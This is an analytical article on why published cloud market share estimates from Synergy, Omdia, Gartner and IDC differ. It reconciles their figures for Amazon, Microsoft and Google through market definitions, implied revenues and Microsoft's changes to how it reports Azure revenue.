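# Cloud market share estimates from Synergy, Canalys (Omdia), Gartner and IDC: why they differ and what they show about compute concentration

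## What does a cloud market share measure, and who publishes the estimates?

Cloud computing is the renting of computing power, storage and software over the internet. Amazon, through its subsidiary Amazon Web Services (AWS), is the largest provider by most counts. Published estimates put Amazon's share of the market at 28%, 32% or nearly 38%, depending on the source and the year.

For the fourth quarter of 2025, Synergy Research Group estimated Amazon's market share at 28%, according to Lightwave's *GenAI boosts Q4 cloud revenues to $119B*, while Omdia's *Global Cloud Infrastructure Spending Rose 29% in Q4 2025* put it at 32%. The highest figure, 37.7%, is Gartner's (2025) estimate for all of 2024 and covers a narrower market.

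A market share is one provider's revenue divided by the revenue of the whole market. For Amazon in 2024, Gartner divided $64.8 billion by $171.8 billion. A research firm first has to decide which services belong to the market, which companies count as sellers and which months to cover. The choice of services changes both revenue figures. Canalys, a research firm that is now part of Omdia, put Amazon's 2024 cloud revenue at more than $100 billion because it counted a broader set of services.

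A cloud market share measures only sales. The servers Google runs for its own search engine bring in no cloud revenue, so they do not count towards its share, however many there are.

### The layers of the market

Analysts usually divide cloud services by how much of the work the provider does. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents computing, storage and networking and runs its own software on them. For example, a shop might rent extra servers for its website before Christmas. Platform as a service (PaaS) adds databases, development tools and similar services that the provider runs and the customer builds on. A company with a restaurant-booking app might rent a database that the provider updates and backs up. Software as a service (SaaS) is a finished application, such as the word processor in Google Workspace.

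Hosted private cloud is cloud infrastructure that a provider runs for a single customer. A hospital might pay for it to keep patient records on machines that no other customer uses.

SaaS is the largest of these layers. In November 2024, Gartner (2024) forecast that customers would spend about $251 billion on SaaS that year, compared with roughly $170 billion on IaaS and $172 billion on PaaS. *Worldwide Public Cloud Services Revenues Grew 19.9% Year Over Year in 2023* (2024), from the research firm International Data Corporation (IDC), divides the same market a little differently. More recent free figures are incomplete. Gartner (2026) has updated its IaaS totals, and Minonne (2026), in *Global Public Cloud Spending to Surpass $1 Trillion in 2026*, gives IDC's forecast for the whole market without a dollar figure for each layer.

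| Layer | IDC, 2023 ($bn) | Gartner, 2024 forecast ($bn) | Newest free figure, for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IaaS | 133.4 | 169.8 | $287.3bn (Gartner) |
| PaaS | 123.3 | 171.6 | Growth of more than 37% (Minonne) |
| SaaS | 412.5 | 250.8 | More than half of the total (Minonne) |
| Rented desktops | no separate figure | 3.5 | none |
| Total | 669.2 | 595.7 | More than $1,000bn (Minonne) |

IDC's total for 2023 is higher than Gartner's for 2024, although the market grew by about a fifth in between. Nearly all of the discrepancy is in SaaS. IDC's SaaS figure combines $298.5 billion of applications with $114 billion of what it calls system infrastructure software. Gartner counted only $206 billion of SaaS for the same year, according to a table reprinted by CXO Insight Middle East. The IaaS figures are close, at $133 billion from IDC and $140 billion from Gartner. The two firms therefore disagree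 mostly about the size of the software market, which matters little for a question about computing power.

IaaS and PaaS are harder to separate than they appear in the table, because large providers sell them together as integrated platforms. Gartner has a separate category for these platforms and expected them to take in $301 billion in 2025, or 72% of all spending on IaaS and PaaS. When one bill covers a database, the computer it runs on and the network connection, someone has to decide how much of it to count as IaaS and how much as PaaS.

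Totals can also change when the categories do. In May 2024, Gartner (2024) forecast that customers would spend $675.4 billion on public cloud services that year. By November the forecast for the same year was $595.7 billion, almost $80 billion less. Expected spending on PaaS and SaaS had hardly changed, but the November table left out the May table's row for business-process services, such as outsourced administrative work delivered through the cloud, which probably explains most of the drop.

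IaaS is the layer closest to the physical machines, and most of it is still ordinary computing rather than AI. Gartner publishes a separate figure for "AI-optimized" IaaS, meaning infrastructure for training and running AI models. The figure was $21.5 billion in 2025, just under 10% of all IaaS, and Gartner expects it to reach $42.3 billion, or about 15%, in 2026. A company's share of the IaaS market could differ substantially from its share of AI-optimized IaaS.

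### The four research firms

**Synergy Research Group**, now owned by the semiconductor-focused analysis company TechInsights, publishes quarterly estimates covering IaaS, PaaS and hosted private cloud. According to TechInsights' *Cloud Infrastructure Services*, Synergy tracks more than 120 providers. It publishes quickly. Its *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) came out on July 30, one month after the quarter ended, when some providers had not yet reported earnings. The free releases give the market total, the shares of the three largest providers in whole percentages, and the names of some fast-growing smaller providers.

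Synergy does not state the size of hosted private cloud in these releases, but its other numbers allow a rough estimate. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 63% of the whole market and 67% of the public part. If these three sell almost no hosted private cloud, the public part is about 94% of the total and hosted private cloud is the remaining 6%. Rounding in the published shares could move that result by roughly three points either way.

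Synergy also counts a broad range of companies as cloud infrastructure providers. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), an article in the trade publication CRN, reports that Synergy's top 20 for the third quarter of 2026 includes the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, the data-software companies Snowflake and Databricks, and CoreWeave, the largest of the "neoclouds", which are newer providers that mainly rent out AI chips. Including AI developers could cause some spending to be counted twice. Anthropic rents much of its computing from Amazon and Google, so the market total may include both a customer's payment to Anthropic and Anthropic's payment to its suppliers. Synergy's free releases contain no rule for handling this overlap.

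**Omdia**, part of the Nasdaq-listed company Informa TechTarget, continues the quarterly series that Canalys started. Channel Post MEA's *Global Cloud Infrastructure Spending Rose 22% In Q2 2025* still attributes that quarter's figures to "Canalys (part of Omdia)", while later figures carry Omdia's name alone. Omdia publishes its estimates later than Synergy. Its release for the final quarter of 2025 mentions products that Microsoft introduced in March 2026, so it appeared at least two months after the quarter closed. Like Synergy, Omdia publishes the market total and the shares of the top three providers for free.

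Omdia defines its market as the sum of IaaS, PaaS, bare metal (whole physical servers for rent), containers (software packaged to run on any machine) and serverless services, where the customer supplies code without managing a server. Third-party providers must host these services and offer them over the internet. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* reproduces older Canalys releases. The one for the third quarter of 2023 also includes "dedicated hosted private infrastructure" and the infrastructure that software companies rent to run their SaaS products, though not the SaaS revenue itself. Both were gone from the wording a year later. Canalys may have removed some revenue from its count or only shortened the sentence, so it is risky to assume that hosted private cloud is the whole difference between Omdia's market and Synergy's.

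**Gartner** publishes IaaS market shares once a year. Its free table for 2024 appeared in August 2025, more than seven months after the year ended, so it is much less current than the quarterly series. But it is more precise, giving revenue in millions of dollars and shares to a tenth of a percent for Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba and Huawei. It groups all other companies under "Others", with $30.8 billion in revenue. Gartner's August 2026 release has newer market totals but no shares for individual companies.

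Gartner reports that IaaS grew by 25.3% in 2025 to $222.2 billion, which implies about $177 billion for 2024, but the earlier market-share table listed $171.8 billion. Either Gartner revised 2024 upward by about $5 billion or it counts slightly different things in its forecasts and its market-share work.

**IDC** has the widest scope. Its Worldwide Semiannual Public Cloud Services Tracker covers IaaS, PaaS and both kinds of SaaS, and follows more than 850 companies. Microsoft ranks ahead of Amazon on this measure because it sells a great deal of software as well as infrastructure. IDC also has a narrower category, "foundational cloud services", which is closer to what Synergy and Omdia measure. IDC's *Worldwide Public Cloud Services Revenues Surpass $500 Billion in 2022* (2023) defines it as IaaS, PaaS and system infrastructure software combined. This includes computing, storage, databases,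 tools for building applications, and services such as load balancing, which spreads traffic across several servers.

IDC updates the tracker twice a year but does not release worldwide company shares on that schedule. The latest free release that includes them appears to be the one from June 2024, which gives shares for 2023. The tracker has continued since then, and IDC's *Indian Public Cloud Services Market to Reach $30.4 Billion by 2029* (2025) uses its data for the second half of 2024. IDC also revises its estimates for past years. It first estimated the 2022 market at $545.8 billion and a year later at $558.3 billion, with the whole increase in PaaS and SaaS rather than IaaS.

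### How analysts arrive at a number

Analysts start with what companies report to their investors. For Amazon, this provides most of what they need, because Amazon publishes AWS revenue separately every quarter. Few other companies' figures are as easy to use. Many report a "cloud" figure that combines infrastructure with finished software, which analysts then have to split themselves.

Oracle, for example, reported total cloud revenue of $11.6 billion for the quarter it announced in September 2026, while Haranas gives Synergy's estimate of its share as 4% of a $168 billion market. Multiplying the share by the market size gives an implied revenue of about $6.7 billion, or at most $7.6 billion after allowing for rounding. Synergy must have left out at least $4 billion of what Oracle calls cloud revenue, presumably because it comes from business applications. The periods also differ slightly,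 since Oracle's financial quarter runs from June to August and Synergy's from July to September.

Microsoft's share was harder to estimate for years because the company did not publish quarterly revenue for its cloud platform, Azure. In 2025, it still reported Azure sales within a larger business group that also sold server software, according to CRN's *AWS Vs. Microsoft Vs. Google Cloud Earnings Q2 2025 Face-Off*. Analysts had to estimate how much of that group's revenue came from Azure, and then how much of Azure's revenue came from infrastructure. They sometimes revised their methods. Synergy Research Group disclosed in a footnote to *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3* (2024) that it had moved some Azure revenue from IaaS and PaaS to SaaS. This lowered Microsoft's share of cloud infrastructure even though its customers were buying the same services.

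Some companies disclose very little about their cloud revenue. A privately owned company does not have to publish quarterly accounts, and a large group may not mention a small cloud business at all. Analysts have to model this revenue from whatever evidence they can find, such as executives' public statements, known contracts or the number of data centers a company operates. The four firms do not describe these models in their free releases. Errors in these estimates affect every company's share, because each share is a company's revenue divided by a market total that includes them. If an analyst misses a group of fast-growing neoclouds, Amazon's share comes out too high even when the estimate of Amazon's own revenue is correct.

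Much of the information needed to check these estimates is available only to paying clients. TechInsights sells Synergy's quarterly shares for each type of service, its regional and country figures, and its five-year forecasts. Without the shares by service, an outsider cannot compare Synergy's estimate for IaaS alone with Gartner's. Gartner refers readers of its free table to two client reports for more detail.

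IDC charges $7,500 for its 14-page 2026 guide to what it counts as IaaS. The free table of contents lists a section on how IDC allocates revenue among the segments of the IaaS market. Anyone can compare Amazon's published share with Amazon's accounts. But for a company like Oracle, an outsider can only estimate how much revenue an analyst excluded and has to guess which products it came from.

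## How far apart are the figures, and what explains the gaps?

Published estimates of Amazon's share range from 12.4% to 39.0%, depending on the market and the year. The table below lists each firm's newest freely available figures and some older ones for comparison. The Q4 2025 figures come from Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* (2026) and from Omdia. Only IDC (2024) provides recent shares that include SaaS.

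| Firm and period | What the market includes | Market total | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy, Q3 2026, via Haranas | IaaS, PaaS, hosted private cloud | $168bn | 26% | 19% | 16% |
| Synergy Research Group, Q2 2026 | same | $143.4bn | 28% | 20% | 15% |
| Synergy Research Group, Q4 2025 | same | $119.1bn | 28% | 21% | 14% |
| Omdia, Q4 2025 | IaaS, PaaS | $110.9bn | 32% | 22% | 12% |
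| Gartner, full year 2024 | IaaS | $171.8bn | 37.7% | 23.9% | 9.0% |
| Gartner, full year 2023 | IaaS | $140.2bn | 39.0% | 23.0% | 8.2% |
| IDC, full year 2023 | IaaS, PaaS, SaaS | $669.2bn | 12.4% | 16.8% | in the top five |

Only Synergy appears to have released free market share figures for 2026, and IDC's are nearly three years old. By Synergy's count, the market doubled in the two years to September 2026, so comparing Gartner's 37.7% with Synergy's 26% would mix a difference in definitions with almost two years of market change.

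### The fourth quarter of 2025

Synergy and Omdia both published shares for the final quarter of 2025, so they can be compared directly. The table gives each provider's implied revenue, its share multiplied by the market total. The ranges in parentheses allow for rounding of up to half a percentage point either way. The reported revenue in the last column is from CRN's *Global Cloud Market Share Q4 2025; Google Grows, AWS’ Lead Narrows*.

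| Provider | Synergy, implied ($bn) | Omdia, implied ($bn) | Reported by the company ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 33.3 (32.8–33.9) | 35.5 (34.9–36.0) | 35.6 |
| Microsoft | 25.0 (24.4–25.6) | 24.4 (23.8–25.0) | no quarterly Azure figure at the time |
| Google | 16.7 (16.1–17.3) | 13.3 (12.8–13.9) | 17.7, including Workspace |
| All others | 44.1 | 37.7 | |
| Total | 119.1 | 110.9 | |

Omdia's implied revenue for Amazon is almost exactly what AWS reported, while Synergy's is $2.3 billion lower. Even if Amazon's share was just under 28.5% before rounding, Synergy counted no more than $33.9 billion, so it left out at least $1.6 billion of AWS's sales.

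The four-point gap between 28% and 32% therefore arises because the firms count different amounts of Amazon revenue and divide by different totals. Dividing Synergy's $33.3 billion by Omdia's total of $110.9 billion gives about 30%, so the difference in totals accounts for roughly two points and the difference in revenue for the other two. Changing the revenue first gives nearly the same split.

Rounding cannot fully explain the gap. Even if Synergy's figure were almost 28.5% before rounding and Omdia's were 31.5%, they would still be three points apart.

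Synergy's figures for AWS are also lower than AWS's reported revenue in other quarters. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q1 2026* gives reported revenue of $37.6 billion for the first quarter of 2026, while Synergy's 28% share implies about $36 billion. For the third quarter of 2026, Haranas gives reported revenue of $46 billion, while Synergy's share implies $43.7 billion. Synergy seems to routinely leave out around 5% of AWS's revenue.

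The two firms' implied revenues for Microsoft are only $0.6 billion apart and the ranges overlap, so the one-point difference in share could come entirely from their different market totals. This close agreement is somewhat surprising, since Microsoft was the hardest of the three to estimate. The agreement does not show that either estimate was right, because both firms worked from the same limited disclosures.

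Synergy and Omdia disagree most about Google. Synergy's implied revenue for Google is $3.4 billion higher than Omdia's, and rounding can explain at most about $1.2 billion of that difference. The published shares, 14% from Synergy and 12% from Omdia, understate the disagreement because Synergy uses a larger market total. With Omdia's total, Synergy's revenue figure would give Google a 15% share.

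Google's accounts don't show which firm is closer. Its reported cloud revenue combines infrastructure and data analytics with collaboration tools, as Capacity's *Tech giants' clouds drive market growth of 37%* notes. These tools are mainly Google Workspace, which is SaaS and therefore outside the market that either firm measures. Analysts have to estimate Workspace revenue and subtract it, and the two firms subtract very different amounts. Omdia's figure is about $4.4 billion below Google's reported revenue, while Synergy's is about $1 billion below.

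Omdia has deducted a fairly steady proportion of Google's reported cloud revenue. It put Google's share at 11% in both the second and third quarters of 2025, which again implies revenue roughly 25% below what Google reported. A fixed rule for separating Workspace from the rest would produce this pattern. Omdia also estimated that Google Cloud grew by 50% in the final quarter of 2025, slightly faster than the 48% in CRN's account of Google's results. Removing a slower-growing software business would raise the growth rate.

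Synergy's deduction has been less steady, rising from at most $1.6 billion in the final quarter of 2025 to at least $2.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when Google reported $30.7 billion. Workspace is unlikely to have grown that quickly. Google may have started earning more from something else that Synergy does not count as a cloud service, such as AI chips sold outright to customers, or Synergy may have changed its estimate.

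### What the sums prove and what remains a guess

The calculations above need only published numbers, so their results hold whatever methods the firms use. They show that Synergy counts less Amazon revenue than AWS reports, and that the firms count different amounts of Google revenue. Synergy's market total is also $8.2 billion higher than Omdia's. The implied revenue of the three largest providers accounts for only about $1.8 billion of that difference, and smaller companies account for the remaining $6.4 billion or so, although rounding makes this split approximate.

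The reasons for the gaps are harder to establish. Synergy excludes SaaS from its market, and AWS sells some finished applications, such as the call-center product Amazon Connect. These could account for the missing AWS revenue, but Synergy's free releases do not list the AWS products it excludes. Omdia's near-exact match with AWS's accounts suggests that it counts all of AWS's revenue, even though its market definition does not include SaaS. Omdia could instead have removed some revenue and added a similar amount from elsewhere, but that would be an unlikely coincidence.

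Hosted private cloud could explain the difference in totals, because Synergy includes it and Omdia's current definition does not mention it. Synergy put the three largest providers' share at 63% of its whole market and 68% of public cloud alone. If the three sell almost no hosted private cloud, the public part of Synergy's market is worth about $110 billion, close to Omdia's total of $110.9 billion.

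However, this explanation does not fit the previous quarter well. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts the total for the third quarter of 2025 at $107 billion, while Omdia's total was $102.6 billion. The gap therefore grew from about $4 billion to about $8 billion in three months. Hosted private cloud cannot have grown nearly that much, since Synergy's public segment was growing faster than its market as a whole. The firms must also differ on something else, possibly how they count neoclouds and other fast-growing newcomers. Even if the totals matched, the firms would still disagree about Amazon and Google, with the two differences partly canceling out.

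### Why Gartner gives Amazon a higher share

Gartner's 37.7% is a share of IaaS alone, based on $64.8 billion of Amazon revenue in 2024. AWS's total revenue that year was about $108 billion, which can be calculated from later quarters' revenue and growth rates. For example, CRN's *Global Cloud Market Share Q3 2025* gives AWS revenue of $33 billion, up 20% on the year before, which implies about $27.5 billion in the third quarter of 2024. Cloudwards' *AWS, Azure and Google Cloud Lead Q2 2025 Cloud Market Earnings* allows the same calculation for the second quarter, and CRN's articles on later quarters supply most of the other figures needed.

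Gartner therefore classed about 60% of AWS's revenue as IaaS. The other 40%, about $43 billion, is presumably mostly PaaS, such as databases and development tools.

Removing $43 billion of Amazon's revenue raises its share because the market shrinks by a larger proportion. In November 2024, Gartner forecast that IaaS and PaaS together would be worth about $341 billion in 2024, split almost evenly between the two. AWS's full $108 billion would be about 32% of that combined market, the same share that Omdia published for late 2025. Excluding PaaS removes 40% of Amazon's revenue but half of the market, which raises Amazon's share to nearly 38%. This is a rough check, because it combines a forecast with actual revenue and assumes that all AWS revenue comes from IaaS or PaaS.

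A provider's share can be lower or higher in Gartner's narrower market than in Synergy's. Gartner gave Google 9.0% of IaaS in 2024, whereas Synergy gave it 12% of cloud infrastructure in the final quarter of that year, according to CRN. Alibaba's share is higher in Gartner's market, at 7.2% compared with 4% in Synergy's. Google apparently earns more of its cloud revenue from PaaS, and Alibaba more from basic infrastructure. Switching from Synergy to Gartner therefore changes the relative sizes of the companies as well as Amazon's lead.

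If the same 60% of AWS's revenue counted as IaaS in 2025, Amazon would have had about $78 billion of the $222.2 billion market that Gartner reported, or roughly 35%. The assumption seems reasonable for a rough estimate, since Gartner's figure for Amazon's IaaS revenue grew 18.6% in 2024, about as fast as AWS overall.

### Microsoft leads once software is included

Counting SaaS moves Microsoft ahead of Amazon. IDC put Microsoft first in 2023 with 16.8% of all public cloud services, followed by Amazon with 12.4%. Multiplied by IDC's market total of $669.2 billion, these shares come to about $112 billion for Microsoft and $83 billion for Amazon. For the first half of 2024, Synergy Research Group's *A Robust and Flourishing Cloud Ecosystem Hits $427 Billion* also ranked Microsoft first across SaaS and cloud infrastructure services, followed by Amazon, Google and Salesforce.

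Both sources are old, but small details of measurement probably don't explain Microsoft's lead in this broader market. The lead was more than four percentage points in IDC's figures, and Amazon's share had fallen from 13.5% the year before, according to OnMSFT.

Including software also makes the market look much less concentrated. In 2023, the five largest companies held 40.5% of IDC's market, which includes software, while the five largest providers held about 82% of Gartner's IaaS market. One reason is that thousands of companies sell finished applications. In IDC's figures for 2019, nearly three quarters of SaaS spending went to companies outside the top five, while Amazon and Microsoft alone took more than half of IaaS and PaaS revenue.

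### A combined share from the wrong market

Some published figures are misquoted. CRN reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 68% of total spending on cloud infrastructure services in the fourth quarter of 2025, but the same article lists their shares as 28%, 21% and 14%, which add up to 63%.

Rounding cannot explain the five-point gap between CRN's 68% and the 63% sum of the three published shares. Each share could be almost half a point higher than published, which would bring the sum to at most 64.5%. The 68% comes from a different sentence in Synergy Research Group's release, which covers only public cloud. CRN combined this share of the smaller market with the total for the larger one.

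The mistake has recurred. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* gives 67% as the three companies' share of the whole market, although their separate shares again add up to 63%. Synergy Research Group's release for that quarter confirms that 67% is their share of public cloud. BTW Media made a similar error for the first quarter of 2026, giving a combined 67% beside separate shares of 28%, 21% and 14%. It also described the whole $128.6 billion market as public cloud spending, which obscures why the figures don't match.

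The five-point error can create a false trend. ServerNews' *Квартальный объём мирового рынка облачных инфраструктур вырос в полтора раза* (2026), a Russian-language summary of Synergy's release for the third quarter of 2026, gives the combined share as 61%. Comparing that with CRN's 68% would give a loss of seven points in nine months, but the correct comparison is with 63%, which gives a loss of about two points.

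Small mismatches in the figures are usually harmless. For the third quarter of 2025, Synergy Research Group published shares of 29%, 20% and 13%, which add up to 62%, but it gave the combined share as 63%. Synergy presumably added the exact figures before rounding.

### What the series agree on

Synergy, Omdia and Gartner all rank Amazon first, Microsoft second and Google third in infrastructure. Of the differences in scope described above, only the inclusion of SaaS changes that order. The three firms also agree that Google is gaining share. Its share rose from 12% to 16% in Synergy's figures between the end of 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, and from 8.2% to 9.0% in Gartner's between 2023 and 2024. Canalys put it at 10% in the first quarter of 2024, as DT Next reported, and Omdia put it at 12% by the end of 2025.

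The evidence for Amazon's decline is more mixed. Gartner and IDC both show its share falling by about a point in the latest year they cover. Synergy shows a longer decline, with Amazon's third-quarter share falling from 34% in 2022 to 29% in 2025 and 26% in 2026, as CRN reported the figures over the years.

Part of the earlier drop may be due to revisions. Synergy Research Group's November 2025 review put Amazon's share at just over 32% in 2021, which is hard to reconcile with 34% a year later if the share was gradually falling. Synergy has probably lowered some of its older estimates since publishing them. Figures from a single release are therefore safer for measuring a trend than figures collected from several years of news articles.

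Omdia's series shows no long-term decline in Amazon's share. Canalys put it at 32% in the third quarter of 2021, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Strong growth for global cloud infrastructure spending by hyperscalers and enterprise customers*, and Omdia put it at 32% at the end of 2025. But Omdia also estimated that AWS grew by 24% over the last year of that period while the market grew by 29%, which implies that Amazon's share was about 33% at the end of 2024. Omdia's figures therefore point to a recent decline, but a much smaller one than Synergy's.

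The firms disagree about Microsoft, though. Synergy put its share at 20% or 21% throughout 2025, and Gartner estimated that it gained almost a percentage point in 2024. In the Canalys and Omdia series, its share fell from 25% in early 2024 to 22% at the end of 2025. Yet Azure was growing faster than AWS at the start of that period and faster than the whole market at the end. A company that grows faster than its market should gain share, so the drop probably reflects a change in what the analysts counted as Azure.

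## How did Microsoft's reporting affect the estimates, and how accurate were they?

Microsoft did not publish quarterly Azure revenue until September 2026. Before then, it gave investors a growth rate for Azure but not its sales, according to Nellis (2026) in *Microsoft to reveal Azure cloud sales in financial reporting shift*. Of its two main competitors, Amazon has reported AWS revenue separately since 2015 and Alphabet has reported Google Cloud revenue since 2020, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft изменила структуру отчётности и теперь будет сообщать данные об облаке Azure* (2026).

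Microsoft at first disclosed only thresholds for Azure's revenue. In mid-2025, executives said that "Azure and other cloud services" had brought in more than $75 billion in fiscal 2025, which ended that June, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft said that Azure had passed $100 billion. On September 2, 2026, it published Azure revenue for each of the previous eight quarters and promised to report it every quarter from then on. On October 28, in the first of these regular reports, Microsoft gave Azure revenue of $33.17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 48% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026).

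### Why a growth rate was not enough

A growth rate gives the ratio between two revenue figures but not the figures themselves. If Azure grew by 40%, its revenue could have gone from $10 billion to $14 billion or from $20 billion to $28 billion. More years of growth rates don't help, because the starting value is still unknown. Analysts needed at least one dollar figure to start from, and any error in it would carry through to all later quarters.

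SiliconANGLE's *What Microsoft's financial disclosures reveal about Azure's market position* (2024) describes leaked documents from the court case over Microsoft's purchase of the game company Activision, which put Microsoft's cloud infrastructure revenue at $34 billion for fiscal 2022, much less than analysts had assumed. SiliconANGLE's research arm, theCUBE Research, then cut its 2023 Azure estimate by more than $20 billion, which lowered Azure's market share by seven or eight percentage points. According to SiliconANGLE, few other firms adjusted their numbers.

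Analysts could also narrow the range by using a larger revenue line that Microsoft published, "server products and cloud services", which combined Azure with software that customers run on their own servers. This line grew by $31.0 billion in fiscal 2026, while Azure grew by 41%. If the server software had no growth, Azure's revenue the year before must have been $31.0 billion divided by 0.41, or about $75.6 billion, which is consistent with the "more than $75 billion" that executives had given. But the server software's growth is a guess. If its revenue rose by 3%, the result would be about $74 billion, and if it fell by 3%, about $77 billion.

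Microsoft also published two other figures, "Microsoft Cloud" and "Intelligent Cloud", which sound like Azure revenue but are poor substitutes for it. Microsoft Cloud includes business subscriptions to Microsoft 365 and other finished applications as well as Azure. Its revenue was $214.4 billion in fiscal 2026, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*, and Azure accounted for less than half of that.

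Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud segment combined Azure with server software and support services. The table compares it with the recast Azure figures from the company's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to investors filed with the US securities regulator.

| Quarter | Azure, recast ($bn) | Intelligent Cloud ($bn) | Azure relative to Intelligent Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 16.0 | 24.1 | 66% |
| Q4 2024 | 17.3 | 25.5 | 68% |
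| Q1 2025 | 18.5 | 26.8 | 69% |
| Q2 2025 | 20.7 | 29.9 | 69% |
| Q3 2025 | 22.4 | 30.9 | 72% |
| Q4 2025 | 24.1 | 32.9 | 73% |
| Q1 2026 | 26.0 | 34.7 | 75% |
| Q2 2026 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 75% |

Azure's share of the segment's revenue rose from two thirds to three quarters in under two years, so an analyst who assumed a fixed ratio would have made a growing error. Counting the whole segment as Azure would have produced a larger one. In the third quarter of 2024, the segment's $24.1 billion would have given Microsoft 29% of the market as Synergy measures it, close behind Amazon's 31%, while the recast Azure figure gives it 19%.

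### The redefinition of 2024 and the break in Synergy's series

Microsoft's reported growth rate for Azure covered more than infrastructure. Until August 2024, the Azure line included Enterprise Mobility + Security, which companies use to manage employees' devices and accounts, and per-user subscriptions to Power BI, a program for analyzing and charting data. Microsoft then moved both products to Microsoft 365 and a small part of its search business into Azure (*Form 8-K*, 2024).

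This raised Azure's growth rate for fiscal 2024 from 30% to 33%, because the removed products had been growing more slowly than the rest. It also reduced Azure's reported revenue. Microsoft did not state by how much, but it lowered its forecast for the Intelligent Cloud segment by $4.8 billion for the next quarter. Some of that reduction came from other changes, such as the transfer of part of the speech-recognition company Nuance. Azure revenue for that quarter was $16.0 billion under the new definition, so it may have been about a quarter to a third higher under the old one.

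In October 2024, SiliconANGLE argued that most analysts had been overstating Azure's market share. Two weeks later, Synergy Research Group lowered its own estimate by moving some Azure revenue to SaaS, which it disclosed in a footnote to its November release. The change also raised Microsoft's share of the software market.

The break is visible in Synergy Research Group's figures. *Cloud Market Growth Stays Strong in Q2* (2024) put Microsoft's share at 23% of a $79.1 billion market. Synergy put it at 20% of $83.8 billion the following quarter. Microsoft's implied revenue fell from $18.2 billion to $16.8 billion while the market was growing quickly. The three largest providers' combined share of public cloud also fell, from 73% to 68%.

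CRN's *Cloud Market Share For $84B Q3 2024* listed Microsoft's new 20% share beside the old 23% for both the previous quarter and the previous year. It mentioned the reclassification, but a reader who looked only at the numbers would have thought Microsoft had lost three percentage points in three months.

The timing suggests that Microsoft's redefinition prompted Synergy's. Synergy published the 23% figure on August 1, Microsoft announced its change on August 21, and Synergy's next release contained the footnote. Both changes also moved revenue from infrastructure to software. However, Synergy did not give a reason in the footnote or name the products it reclassified.

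The amounts don't match exactly either. Three percentage points of an $83.8 billion market is about $2.5 billion (between $1.7 billion and $3.4 billion, allowing for rounding), but Microsoft's forecast for the segment fell by $4.8 billion. Synergy may have already been excluding some of the software. Microsoft's announcement most likely led Synergy to review its categories, but the public documents don't prove it.

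Synergy later lowered its estimates for earlier years too. For the third quarter of 2023, it first published shares of 32%, 23% and 11%, or 66% in total, but its November 2025 review put the combined share for that quarter at 61%. Microsoft's reclassification alone would not explain all of the five-point reduction, so Synergy must have lowered other estimates as well.

A similar break may explain the fall in Microsoft's share in the Canalys and Omdia series, since that drop is also three points. But neither firm appears to have published a footnote like Synergy's.

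### What changed in September 2026

Microsoft narrowed its definition of Azure again when it began to publish Azure's revenue. It moved revenue from GitHub's cloud services, other cloud tools for software developers, and Security Copilot (an AI assistant for security staff) to Microsoft 365. It moved revenue from cloud products for healthcare and life sciences to a new line called "Industry solutions". Microsoft now defines Azure revenue as including "cloud and AI consumption-based services and virtual desktop offerings". Customers pay for consumption-based services according to how much they use, rather than a fixed price per employee.

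The change came while the European Commission was considering whether to regulate Azure more strictly (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft finally puts a dollar figure on Azure*). Microsoft has not linked the two, according to Techzine's *Microsoft will start disclosing Azure revenue*.

Under the new definition, Azure brought in $29.42 billion in the second quarter of 2026, almost a third of Microsoft's total revenue. Its revenue for fiscal 2026 was $101.94 billion, up 40% from $72.61 billion the year before. The previously reported growth rate was 41%, so this redefinition changed the growth rate much less than the 2024 one did.

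Microsoft's new definition removed at least $2.4 billion from Azure's fiscal 2025 revenue, which was more than $75 billion on the old definition and $72.61 billion on the new one. Applying the old growth rate to the old figure gives more than $105 billion for fiscal 2026, so the new definition removed at least $3.4 billion that year. In both years, this was more than 3% of Azure's revenue.

### Testing the estimates

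The recast figures provide a check on the analysts' earlier estimates. The table below gives Microsoft's implied revenue, with ranges to allow for rounding in its share. The last column shows the share Microsoft would have had if the analyst firm had counted exactly the revenue Microsoft now reports as Azure. The shares for 2025 and 2026 come from Synergy Research Group, Haranas, Omdia's *Global Cloud Infrastructure Spending Hits $102.6 Billion, up 25% in Q3 2025* and the releases and news reports cited above for the other quarters.

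| Firm and quarter | Published share and market total | Implied revenue ($bn) | Azure, reported or recast ($bn) | Azure as a share of the firm's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy, Q3 2024 | 20% of $83.8bn | 16.8 (16.3–17.2) | 16.0 | 19.1% |
| Synergy, Q3 2025 | 20% of $106.9bn | 21.4 (20.8–21.9) | 22.4 | 20.9% |
| Synergy, Q4 2025 | 21% of $119.1bn | 25.0 (24.4–25.6) | 24.1 | 20.3% |
| Synergy, Q1 2026 | 21% of $128.6bn | 27.0 (26.4–27.6) | 26.0 | 20.2% |
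| Synergy, Q2 2026 | 20% of $143.4bn | 28.7 (28.0–29.4) | 29.4 | 20.5% |
| Synergy, Q3 2026 | 19% of $168bn | 31.9 (31.1–32.8) | 33.2 | 19.7% |
| Omdia, Q3 2025 | 22% of $102.6bn | 22.6 (22.1–23.1) | 22.4 | 21.8% |
| Omdia, Q4 2025 | 22% of $110.9bn | 24.4 (23.8–25.0) | 24.1 | 21.8% |

Both firms' estimates were close. Omdia's implied revenue is within about 1% of Azure's in both quarters, and rounding could explain the whole difference. Synergy's is within 5% in all six quarters, but rounding alone can't fully explain the difference in any of them. For the second quarter of 2026, the unexplained part is only about $20 million, which is too small to mean much.

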